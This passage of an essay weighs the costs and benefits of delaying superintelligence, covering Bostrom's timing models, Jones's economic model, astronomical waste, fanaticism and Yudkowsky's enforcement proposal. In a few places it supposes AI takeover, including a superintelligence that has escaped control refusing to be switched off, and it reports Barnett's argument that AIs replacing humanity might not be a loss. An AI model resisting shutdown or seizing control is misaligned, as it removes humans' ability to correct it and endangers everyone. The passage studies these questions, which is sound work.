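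A small chance of a very long delay can still matter. Suppose a one-year pause has a 10% chance of leading to an AI winter that adds 20 years. The expected delay is then three years, which triples the break-even to 2.25 points if AI would have prevented all deaths, or 0.225 points if it would have prevented a tenth of them. The extra years might also make AI safer, but perhaps not by much, because an AI winter would probably reduce funding for safety research too.

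## What level of AI risk would be worth taking to end the wait?

If superintelligence would save people who would otherwise die, they have a reason to accept some risk of catastrophe to get it sooner. In his paper on timing, Bostrom works out how much risk would be worth taking, counting only the interests of people already alive. He leaves out questions he calls arcane, such as the moral status of digital minds.

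### Surgery or Russian roulette

In 2023 Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette. Someone who plays with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver has a one in six chance of dying and little to gain.

Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works, it adds many years of better health. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die without it, though later and from other causes.

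The surgery comparison is better in one respect, because both choices carry risk. But it exaggerates the urgency. Bostrom's patient has months to live, while the average person has about 40 years, and a patient with 40 years left would usually wait for a safer operation. Surgeons also know roughly how many earlier patients died, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before. Finally, a failed operation kills only the patient, while a failed superintelligence launch could kill everyone.

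### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the gap between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (just over 30). With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. At that rate, a person would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007).

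If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years from it. That is more than 40 years if

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400

or about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

Launching at any risk below 97% raises average life expectancy compared with never launching, but this does not mean that Bostrom would accept such a risk. He adds that the tolerable probability of building a *misaligned* superintelligence could be higher than 97%, because such a system might not kill everyone. But it might also keep people alive in conditions worse than death, which the calculation leaves out.

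### How long to wait

Waiting can make the launch safer, but some people will die before it happens. In Bostrom's timing model, the wait that gives people the longest average life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

- *t* is the best wait in years, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- *p*₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. If it falls by 10% a year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
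- *m*₀ is each person's yearly risk of death before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best policy is to launch at once.

The formula balances the gain from waiting slightly longer against the loss. When the risk of catastrophe is *p*, another year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by about *r* × *p*. But each person has a chance *m*₀ of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *p*. With *m*₁ as a small correction for the ordinary life people enjoy while they wait, the gain and loss are equal when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If safety improves by 10% a year, that risk is 18.6%.

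A world that starts with a 5% risk of AI killing everyone is already below the 18.6% threshold and should launch at once. For the risk to fall to that level, a world that starts at 20% should wait about eight months, and one that starts at 50% should wait 9.4 years.

The table gives some of Bostrom's other results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
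|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both shorten the optimal wait. Suppose the risk is 50%. If it falls each year by only 1% of its current level, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying that year, and so a 1.25% chance of missing a launch that would have succeeded, which outweighs the reduction in risk. If the risk instead falls by 90% a year, waiting is well worth it at first, but after 1.7 years the risk is only about 1% and waiting longer can remove little more. The optimal wait is longest in between, when each year removes enough risk to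 justify the delay but it takes many years to bring the risk down.

Bostrom's death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. He assumes a constant risk of death based on an average of 40 years of remaining life, as if a child were as likely to die this year as at the age of 80. That gives a death rate of 2.5% a year, but only about 0.75% of people will die in the next year. With the real figure, the highest AI risk at which people should launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%, then rises slowly as the people now alive grow older. If the risk starts at 20%, people should therefore wait about ten years instead of eight months, but they should still launch at once if it starts at 5%.

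### Distant years, better years and extra years

Bostrom then applies a discount rate, which economists use to represent how much less people care about a benefit the later it comes. At 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts for half as much as this year. An expected 1,400 years is then worth about as much as 33 years without discounting, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. If the only choice is between superintelligence now and never, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also lengthens the best wait, because it removes most of the value of the centuries that superintelligence might add but leaves most of the value of the near-term years people could lose.

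A better life after the launch has the opposite effect, because people then lose more with each year they wait. But this effect has a limit, because people who stand to gain a great deal also have a strong reason to make sure they survive to enjoy it. If the risk falls by 10% a year and people discount future benefits at 3% a year, launching at once is never best when the risk is above 34%, however good life would be afterwards.

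When life after the launch is much better, discounting shortens the best wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life sooner. If life becomes twice as good and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 7.7 years at a 1.5% discount rate and 5.7 years at 5%.

Extra years of life may become less valuable the more of them a person has. Most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Bostrom models this by raising a person's total discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a figure he takes from studies in health economics.

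The table adds these changes one at a time, for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumption added | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None (all years count equally) | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after the launch | At once | 6.7 years |
| Extra years lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the results. But someone with a value of 0.74 is still very willing to gamble. Without discounting, they would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Researchers also estimated the figure from choices about ordinary lifespans, so it is weak evidence of what people would risk for a thousand years of life.

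### A short pause, taken late

Bostrom's advice to move quickly until the system exists and then pause comes from a version of the model in which the rate of safety progress changes over time. In one of his examples, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years (3.6 months) after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause is 0.3 years if the starting risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. A pause of 1.3 years would cut a 50% risk to about 26%.

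These answers mostly restate the model's assumptions. The fastest stage ends after 3.6 months, the next after 1.3 years and the third after 6.3 years, and in each case people stop waiting exactly when progress slows down. The model therefore supports pausing while safety work is going unusually well, but it cannot predict how long that will last.

Bostrom also considers a case where people can choose how quickly to reach the finished system. Suppose getting there would normally take five years, and the risk starts at 20% or 50% and falls by 5% a year during that time. He finds it best to skip those five years entirely, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, because safety work goes faster on the finished system.

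Tests can improve on a fixed pause when nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Developers can launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing. In one of Bostrom's examples, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. By his measure, people now alive do better on average in both examples, provided that whoever is in charge acts on the results.

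Progress in ordinary medicine would justify a longer pause. If doctors could already keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the best pause for a 50% risk would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if people discounted the future at only 1.5%.

### When the prize is wealth

The economist Charles Jones reached more cautious answers in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), largely because he started with income instead of lifespan. In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year that people use it. They choose how many years to use it, then switch it off and keep the gains.

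Another year of AI makes people 10% richer, which is worth about a tenth of a year's consumption. It also exposes them to a 1% risk of losing everything. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in a year, so at first the gain (0.10) is larger than the loss (0.01 × 6, or 0.06). But as people get richer, each additional purchase adds less to their lives, so a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption. They should stop using AI when that ratio reaches ten, the growth rate (10%) divided by the yearly risk (1%).

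How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
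| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

People with a γ of 1 should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a γ of 2, they should stop after less than five years, because life is already good and more money can improve it only a little. For the same reason, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-time extinction risk of at most 14% if γ is 2, or 8% if γ is 3.

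The model is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, the growth rate divided by the risk falls to five. That is less than the value of a year of life, which is already six times a year's consumption, so people should never use AI, whatever γ is.

Jones's more elaborate versions let AI reduce death rates too, and Bostrom notes that this greatly increases the risk people should tolerate. If someone has a 1% chance of dying each year and discounts the future at 1%, their remaining life is worth 50 discounted years. If AI halved their annual risk of death, their remaining life would be worth about 67 discounted years, so they should accept up to a 25% risk of AI killing them even if it made them no richer.

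Jones therefore arrives at smaller tolerable risks than Bostrom mainly because they consider different benefits from AI. Jones considers extra money, which adds less and less to a life that is already comfortable, while Bostrom considers extra years of life. Anyone who thinks the five-hundredth year would add about as much as the fiftieth should tolerate risks closer to Bostrom's, and anyone who thinks years lose value as quickly as money does should tolerate risks closer to Jones's.

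Jones's model also assumes that people can switch AI off after 4.5 or 40 years and be safe. That may hold for AI that stays under control, but a superintelligence that had escaped control would not let anyone switch it off.

### Adding a pause to Jones's model

Jones's model includes no way for people to make AI safer. In a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Houlden extended it to include safety progress, from either pausing or spending on research, and economic growth without AI. The simplest version of Jones's model can show roughly what effect such changes have.

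If the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, AI adds only eight percentage points of growth for the same 1% risk. People should then stop using AI once a year of life is worth eight times a year's consumption, rather than ten times. With a γ of 1, they would use it for at most 20 years instead of 40.

A pause can make AI worth using by lowering its risk. At a 2% yearly risk, people should never start using AI, but if a pause reduced the risk to 1%, they should use it for between 2.4 and 40 years, depending on γ.

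But safer AI can lead people to take more total risk. Suppose a pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%. With a γ of 2, people should then use AI for 11 years instead of 4.5, and the total risk of extinction rises from 4.4% to 5.3%. They are better off by their own standards, because they gain much more wealth for slightly more risk. But someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction cannot assume that safety research will lower the total risk, because people may respond by using AI for longer.

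### How much depends on 1,400 years

Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and other deaths unrelated to ageing. The exact number matters little. Lowering it to 400 years reduces the highest risk worth taking, in a choice between now and never, from 97% to 90%. Whether superintelligence would defeat ageing at all matters much more. If it gave people only 60 more years on average, and the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would be almost 11 years instead of eight months.

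Doubting that superintelligence would manage this does not change the result much. If a safe superintelligence had only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years of life and a 90% chance of bringing 60, the average would be 194 years, and the highest risk worth taking would still be 79%. The 10% chance contributes 140 of those 194 years. To reject the result, a critic has to deny that a life of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as one of 40, or that average lifespan is the right thing to maximise.

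### What people want from their lives

The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks the paper on both grounds. He thinks ordinary people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom's defenders could say that people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström regards this as a kind of paternalism he cannot support when there is a high chance of killing everyone.

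Häggström's guess is plausible, but he has no survey to support it. People's first reaction to a strange question may differ from what they would choose after thinking about it. Many who have no interest in living to 1,000 would accept a cure for cancer at 60 and another for dementia at 85, and a long series of such cures could add up to a very long life.

He also correctly points out that the paper recommends an immediate launch in some cases where the risk is as high as 95%, but it does so only where safety research achieves nothing. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom recommends waiting 15.5 years.

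Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom counts people's well-being and ignores most of what they care about. Häggström cares about future generations, but a calculation limited to the welfare of people now alive gives that concern no weight. Bostrom does discuss concern for other people. An old woman might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more years to lose, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

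An 80-year-old might accept an operation with a 50% risk of killing her, but refuse it if failure would also kill her grandchildren. Someone who dies of old age leaves behind children, friends and unfinished projects that others can carry on, whereas extinction would leave no one to do so. Bostrom's model doesn't include this difference. Apart from the years of life lost, it counts everyone dying in a single day as no worse than the same number of deaths spread over a century.

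Even a modest wish for the world to continue would justify a much longer wait. Suppose that people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan to make human survival more likely. In the simplest timing model, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, they should then wait up to 19.6 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 18.6%.

Bostrom answered objections like these when he posted the paper on an online forum. He wrote that he would not endorse counting only existing people as the correct view, all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a better, more complicated view, and that it was useful to work out what each part implies. He agreed that people want things the calculation leaves out, but said their wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of extinction, which he had set aside and might never write. When a critic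 said that people also want to live in a world they understand, he replied that most people already do not understand the devices they use, and that AI could explain things better.

This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, since philosophers often follow one assumption to see where it leads. But Häggström calls the restriction a “deniability clause”. He argues that if anyone objects that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can say he was only exploring one point of view, while readers remember the surgery comparison and the advice to hurry. Bostrom conceded to another critic that people might well quote the paper that way. Häggström also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first.

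Häggström was especially worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to go faster. By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown, although he still opposed a halt. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. In reply to a similar point, Bostrom said that a patient makes the final decision about an operation but still benefits from an analysis of the odds. Unlike a patient, however, a developer who used the same analysis would be deciding for everyone else.

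### Nobody controls the date

In both models, a single decision-maker can choose when to launch and when to stop. Bostrom admits that nobody has that much control, that aiming for the ideal date could make the timing worse, and that a badly run pause could backfire in many ways. He therefore says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The difficulty is greatest for his advice to hurry first and pause later, because developers might hurry and then not pause. In his example where development normally takes five years, a starting risk of 20% falls to 10.5% by launch if developers skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years, and to 8.1% if they take the five years and then pause. Hurrying therefore adds 2.4 percentage points of risk. About 3.75% of the people now alive would die over five years, so hurrying could save lives on balance if superintelligence would have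 prevented most of those deaths.

Without the pause, the risk at launch is 20% if developers hurry and 15.5% if they do not. Those extra 4.5 points of risk would not be justified even if superintelligence could prevent every death during five years of waiting. The case for hurrying therefore depends on a pause that has not yet happened and that competitors may prevent. If the starting risk is 50%, hurrying adds 5.9 points even with the pause, and so causes more deaths than it prevents.

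A late pause of 1.3 years is also longer than any company or country could currently manage alone. A developer with a six-month lead could complete the fastest stage of safety work in Bostrom's example, but only a fifth of the slower, year-long stage that follows. That would cut the risk from 50% to about 33%, compared with 26% after the full 1.3 years. The developer would then have to launch, persuade its rivals to wait, or let one of them launch first.

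## Does the answer change if future generations count?

The break-evens so far count only people alive today. On the impersonal view, there could be so many future people that the 62 million deaths a year hardly affect the result.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing leaves out future generations, but he made the best-known case for putting them first in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He points out that stars are burning their fuel and nobody is using the energy, though an advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives. His argument has six steps.

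1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars.
2. Each star could support about ten billion people, so 10²³ people could live there at the same time.
3. Their lives would be worth living, and a good life counts equally whenever someone lives it.
4. Each second's delay in settling these stars therefore loses more than ten trillion possible lives.
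5. An existential catastrophe, which wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruins its prospects, loses nearly all of them.
6. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically delay settlement only by years or decades.

Steps 5 and 6 reverse the conclusion that step 4 seems to support by itself, that technology should advance as fast as possible. This holds even if computers could also run simulated human minds, which would raise the loss to about 10²⁹ lives for each second of delay. If the stars can support people for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of that time. Raising the risk of losing all of it by one percentage point has the same expected loss. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should therefore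 put safety far ahead of speed.

The size of the future population cancels out of this calculation. Suppose that *V* people would live in each year of a future lasting *T* years. A delay of *d* years loses *V* × *d* years of life, and cutting the risk by *b* saves *b* × *V* × *T*. The two are equal when

*d* = *b* × *T*

A larger population makes delay and extinction worse in the same proportion, so only the length of the future matters.

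| Length of the future | Delay worth accepting for one point less risk | Cut in risk that justifies one year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 0.0000001 points |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 0.0001 points |
| 10,000 years | 100 years | 0.01 points |
| 1,000 years | 10 years | 0.1 points |

If only people now alive count and AI would have prevented every death, a year's delay has to cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points to be justified. If future generations count too and the future lasts a billion years, the required cut is 7.5 million times smaller.

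But humanity may not last that long. If the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, humanity would survive for only about 500 years on average, and one percentage point less risk would be worth about five years of delay. According to a forum summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad builds on this point to argue that reducing existential risk has overwhelming value only if humanity is in a "time of perils", a fairly short dangerous period followed by a very long safe one. Some people expect the safe period because they think humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but Thorstad finds that argument and two others unconvincing.

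Discounting also reduces how long a delay a given cut in risk can justify. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, the whole future is worth only about 100 years at today's value, so cutting risk by one percentage point justifies only about one year of delay. Bostrom says his conclusion can hold under some discounting, but it could not hold at the 3% rate in his 2026 examples.

Even a billion-year future gives no reason to wait 10 million years, because safety research eventually leaves little risk to remove. Suppose that AI's risk falls by 10% a year, and that something else has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year. The rule in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* then implies that the world should launch superintelligence once AI's risk has fallen to about 0.9%. That takes about 29 years from a starting risk of 20%, and 38 years from 50%. Bostrom's 2026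 model, which counts only people now alive, gives optimal delays of eight months and 9.4 years in the same two cases.

Bostrom never claimed that everyone must accept the impersonal conclusion. In the 2003 paper he says that on a person-affecting view, extinction would cut about 40 years from each life, a disaster roughly on the scale of world poverty and disease. If people now alive had even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies, they would have strong reason to want both speed and safety.

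### Would an AI civilisation be worth less?

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, argued in a 2025 forum post that the usual case for delaying AI overlooks a difference between AI and other causes of extinction. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody to settle the stars, but AI systems that killed everyone could settle them instead. A utilitarian counts well-being equally, whatever kind of being has it, so if the AIs could flourish, their civilisation might contain as much value as a human one. On this view, human extinction would still be terrible for the people killed, but it would not leave the universe without value. Barnett compares AIs replacing humans to each human generation dying and another taking its place.

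The philosopher William MacAskill points out that an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, and that human extinction may not be an existential catastrophe, depending on how one defines "humanity".

Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could still favour delay, for example by arguing that the AIs would feel nothing or would create immense suffering. But he says few people who want a delay give evidence for such claims. He suspects most of them want the human species to continue for its own sake.

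Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that it is a very strong claim that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one, and that AIs may not matter morally at all. He also said he values the survival of human civilisation over an AI civilisation that killed everyone. Another commenter argued that people's descendants will share their genes and culture and so care about many of the same things, while AIs probably will not. Barnett answered that developers train AIs on human data, and that an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse than a human one.

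The forum discussion *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gives some reasons to prefer human control. People who reflect carefully on what they want may reach similar conclusions, and the richest people already devote a large share of their wealth to what they call altruism. This is modest evidence, since rich people's gifts today show little about who would control the galaxies or what they would do with them.

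Barnett's argument works only if the human and AI futures are almost exactly equal in expected value, or the AI future is better. Suppose an AI civilisation would be worth 90% as much as a human one. An AI takeover would then destroy only a tenth of the future's value, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of one million years instead of 10 million, which is still far longer than any proposed pause. Barnett recommends suspending judgment about which future would be better, but suspending judgment gives no reason to think they are equally valuable.

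Human control also keeps more options open. People still in charge could later decide to hand the future to AIs, whereas AIs that had killed everyone might be unable or unwilling to bring humans back. This is a good reason to avoid an AI takeover even if we don't know which civilisation would be better, provided that people would use their control wisely.

### How much safety should a year's delay buy?

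In the discussion under his post, Barnett compared deaths from AI with deaths from ageing and disease. He supposed that AI had a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people a year would die during the pause, or 680 million in total (8.3% of the world's population). The pause would therefore lower the average person's chance of being killed by AI by one percentage point, but leave them with an 8.3% chance of dying from something AI might have cured. By the same comparison, a two-year pause that halved the risk would also be worse than no pause, because about 1.7% of people would die during it.

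If AI would have prevented only a tenth of these deaths, however, the ten-year pause would lead to the deaths of 0.83% of people and save 1% in expectation, a small net gain. Barnett had also based his 2% on an old post in which Nanda treated a 1% risk as enough to justify action. Nanda replied that the 1% was a minimum he could easily defend, and that he expected each year of a pause to reduce the risk by notably more than one percentage point.

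Barnett doubts that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, though he acknowledged elsewhere that he had said little to justify this. He would oppose a five-year delay that reduced the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider one that reduced it by ten. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk. If the risk is now 20%, halving it would remove ten points, enough for Barnett to seriously consider the delay.

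In 2025, forum users also debated how much a year's delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Their answers differ mainly because they count different things.

| Cut in risk needed | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 points | Greenblatt, if deaths were the only cost of waiting | Future generations, who greatly outweigh the people who die while waiting |
| 0.1 points | Greenblatt's overall figure | The same, plus the danger of outside shocks during the delay |
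| 0.7 points | Greenblatt's figure for the share of people who die each year | Only people now alive, with every death equal |
| About 1 point | Nanda, for someone who gives future lives no value | The same, rounded up |

Greenblatt's overall figure is 50 times his figure for deaths alone because waiting exposes the world to other disasters. He thinks there is around a 1% chance each year of an outside shock, such as a nuclear war or a severe pandemic, which could leave less careful people in charge of powerful AI. If such a shock would raise the risk by ten percentage points, it would add 0.1 points for each year of waiting, which by itself would account for his overall figure.

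Greenblatt and Barnett also disagreed about how much extinction risk ordinary people would accept to get advanced AI a year sooner. Greenblatt guessed about 0.1 percentage points, because most people care more about children growing up than about old people living longer. As a rough check, he halved the death rate of Americans in their thirties, 0.25% a year, to allow for this preference, though he was not very sympathetic to the method. Barnett thought the figure was closer to one point. He argued that societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction, and that high government debt and falling birth rates show little concern for the distant future. Greenblatt partly agreed, because much medical spending does go to older people. Another participant thought both figures were too high and guessed about 0.01 points.

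These guesses are weak evidence. People may spend little on preventing extinction because they have never thought about it or don't know what to spend money on, and they have children for many reasons other than the survival of the species.

Habryka, of LessWrong, criticised the one-point threshold on different grounds, arguing that a world that accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year to get AI faster would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. Another participant answered that people who wanted to live for 1,000 years would not keep taking this risk, because they would have no need to once they had safe superintelligence. That participant thought AI dangerous enough to justify a delay of about ten years even at the one-point threshold. Habryka would still favour some slowing down if future people did not matter, though less strongly.

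Counting future generations therefore changes the verdict only for some pauses. The verified treaty in the five-year example removes two points of risk for each year of delay, enough to justify the delay on every view in the table. A pause that removed 0.3 points a year would be worthwhile on Greenblatt's view, but if we counted only people now alive, it would be worthwhile only if AI would have prevented less than 40% of deaths.

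### Fanaticism

Bostrom's more cautious estimate is that a billion-year future could contain 10³⁰ lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by one part in a billion billion would save a trillion of those lives in expectation. If only the expected total matters, a government should be willing to kill a billion people to achieve that reduction.

Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A view is fanatical if a large enough benefit can outweigh any certain loss, however unlikely the benefit is. Barnett calls a morality that treats people alive today as a rounding error "ghastly", and says he would reject it even if AI were more dangerous than he believes.

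Defenders of the impersonal view can reply that mass killing would make extinction more likely, because it would provoke wars and destroy the trust countries need to cooperate. This is probably true in nearly every real case. But if a government had good evidence that a massacre would slightly lower the risk of extinction, the impersonal view would still imply that the government should carry it out.

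One way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how valuable the future can be. Suppose that no future, however large, can be worth more than 100 times the lives of everyone now alive, or 830 billion lives. A one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk is then worth at most 830 lives, and can't justify killing a billion people. The future would still count for a great deal, because a one-year delay that led to 62 million deaths would have to lower the risk by only about 0.0075 percentage points to be justified. But any limit is arbitrary, and it could make humanity's survival almost worthless if distant galaxies already contained vast numbers of happy beings, because the universe's value would already be close to the limit.

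Another answer is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. This would rule out the massacre, but it would matter little for most pause proposals, because their supporters expect a pause to reduce the risk by whole percentage points.

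It could matter more to a single campaigner, whose own chance of bringing about a pause is tiny. Greenblatt points out that people don't normally think it irrational to vote, or to enter a lottery with good returns and a one-in-20,000 chance of winning. Ignoring small chances can also fail when many people do it, because the chances add up, like the small effects that Glover's bandits ignore. If a million campaigners each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of bringing about a pause, each might decide not to bother, although together they would have a 63% chance of success.

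The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that fanaticism is hard to avoid without accepting something else that seems wrong. In their example, someone who is certain to get one more year of good life can exchange it for a 99.9% chance of 100 years, then exchange that for a slightly smaller chance of 10,000 years, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by 100 and the chance of winning by 0.999, which looks like an excellent bargain. But after 10,000 exchanges, the chance of getting anything is about one in 22,000. Anyone who refuses to end up there has to either turn down one of the bargains or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

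A different kind of answer relies on moral constraints, which limit what people may do to bring about a better outcome. A constraint against killing innocent people forbids the massacre whatever the expected total. But it gives less protection to patients who die of disease during a pause, so someone who accepts it could still support a very long pause for a tiny reduction in risk.

### Choosing between the views

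Many people are unsure whether the person-affecting view or the impersonal view is right. Suppose a minister gives the person-affecting view a 70% chance of being correct and the impersonal view 30%. She is considering a one-year pause that would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and she assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented every death that year.

On the person-affecting view, the pause saves 8.3 million lives in expectation and loses 62 million, a net loss of about 54 million. On the impersonal view, if the future contains 10 trillion people, a tiny fraction of Bostrom's estimate, the pause saves about 10 billion lives in expectation.

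The simplest method is to multiply each result by the probability that the view is correct, and add them up:

0.7 × (−54 million) + 0.3 × 10 billion ≈ 3 billion

The minister should therefore pause, even though she thinks pausing is probably wrong. The same would be true if she gave the impersonal view only a 1% chance of being right. With Bostrom's 10³⁰ lives, a chance of one in a billion billion would be enough. Under averaging, the view with the largest numbers determines the choice, so the problem of fanaticism returns even for someone who doubts the impersonal view.

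It also assumes that the two views measure value on the same scale, which they may not. The minister could instead score each view's preferred choice as 1 and the other as −1, then weight the scores by her credence in each view. The pause would then score 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1, or −0.4, so by this method she should reject it. But the method ignores how much is at stake on each view, so the view with 70% credence would win even if the choice made little difference by that view's standards.

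Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have suggested imagining a "moral parliament" in which each view gets delegates in proportion to its chance of being correct, here 70 and 30. A view on which more lives are at stake gets no extra seats. The 70 delegates could win every vote, so Bostrom proposed that delegates should negotiate as if each side's chance of getting its way equalled its share of the seats, which gives the minority something to bargain with.

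In this case the two sides could agree on a shorter pause. In Bostrom's 2026 example where safety work goes fastest at the start, the first 3.6 months provide about 70% of the risk reduction of a full year's pause. If the same is true here, the delegates face these choices.

| Option | Lives gained or lost on the person-affecting view | Lives gained on the impersonal view |
|---|---|---|
| A 30% chance of a one-year pause | −16 million | 3 billion |
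| A certain pause of 3.6 months | −13 million | 7 billion |

Both sides prefer the short pause, so the minister should choose it. The answer might change if the delegates were also discussing other policies, because they could trade votes. For example, the impersonal delegates might support a large medical programme in return for a full year's pause. Nobody has worked out exactly how the delegates should bargain or what should be on their agenda. It is also unclear what they should do if one view forbids a policy outright, since its delegates might refuse to trade.

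## How many people could die in enforcing a pause?

One capable country could undo a ban on superintelligence by ignoring it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A ban meant to last for decades therefore has to hold back countries that never agreed to it. If persuasion and sanctions fail, the participating countries must either use force or let the ban collapse.

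### What Yudkowsky proposed

In a TIME article published on March 29, 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, members should fear war less than a breach of the moratorium and “be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike”. He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would “run some risk of nuclear exchange” to make large training runs less likely.

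VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said the theorist wanted to threaten countries with nuclear attack if they continued researching advanced AI. It added that his measures would inevitably cause a wider war and kill millions or even billions of people.

Yudkowsky responded to such readings in two additions over the next two days. He wrote that he had not suggested nuclear strikes and that the taboo on using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. He meant that members should bomb the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in return.

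Three commitments are easy to confuse here:

- Accepting a risk of war means carrying out a policy although another country may respond with force.
- Threatening force means announcing an attack in advance, in the hope of never having to make it.
- Striking first means attacking a country that has not attacked anyone.

Yudkowsky supported all three, but only with conventional weapons. VICE was therefore wrong about the nuclear threat, and "inevitably" was too strong, but it was right that bombing a nuclear power could start a nuclear war, which Yudkowsky never denied. He wanted the threat made public because a country that wrongly expected its rivals to back down might keep building. He conceded that it would be extraordinary to bind countries that had not signed any agreement, and said he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

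### What the 2025 draft would allow

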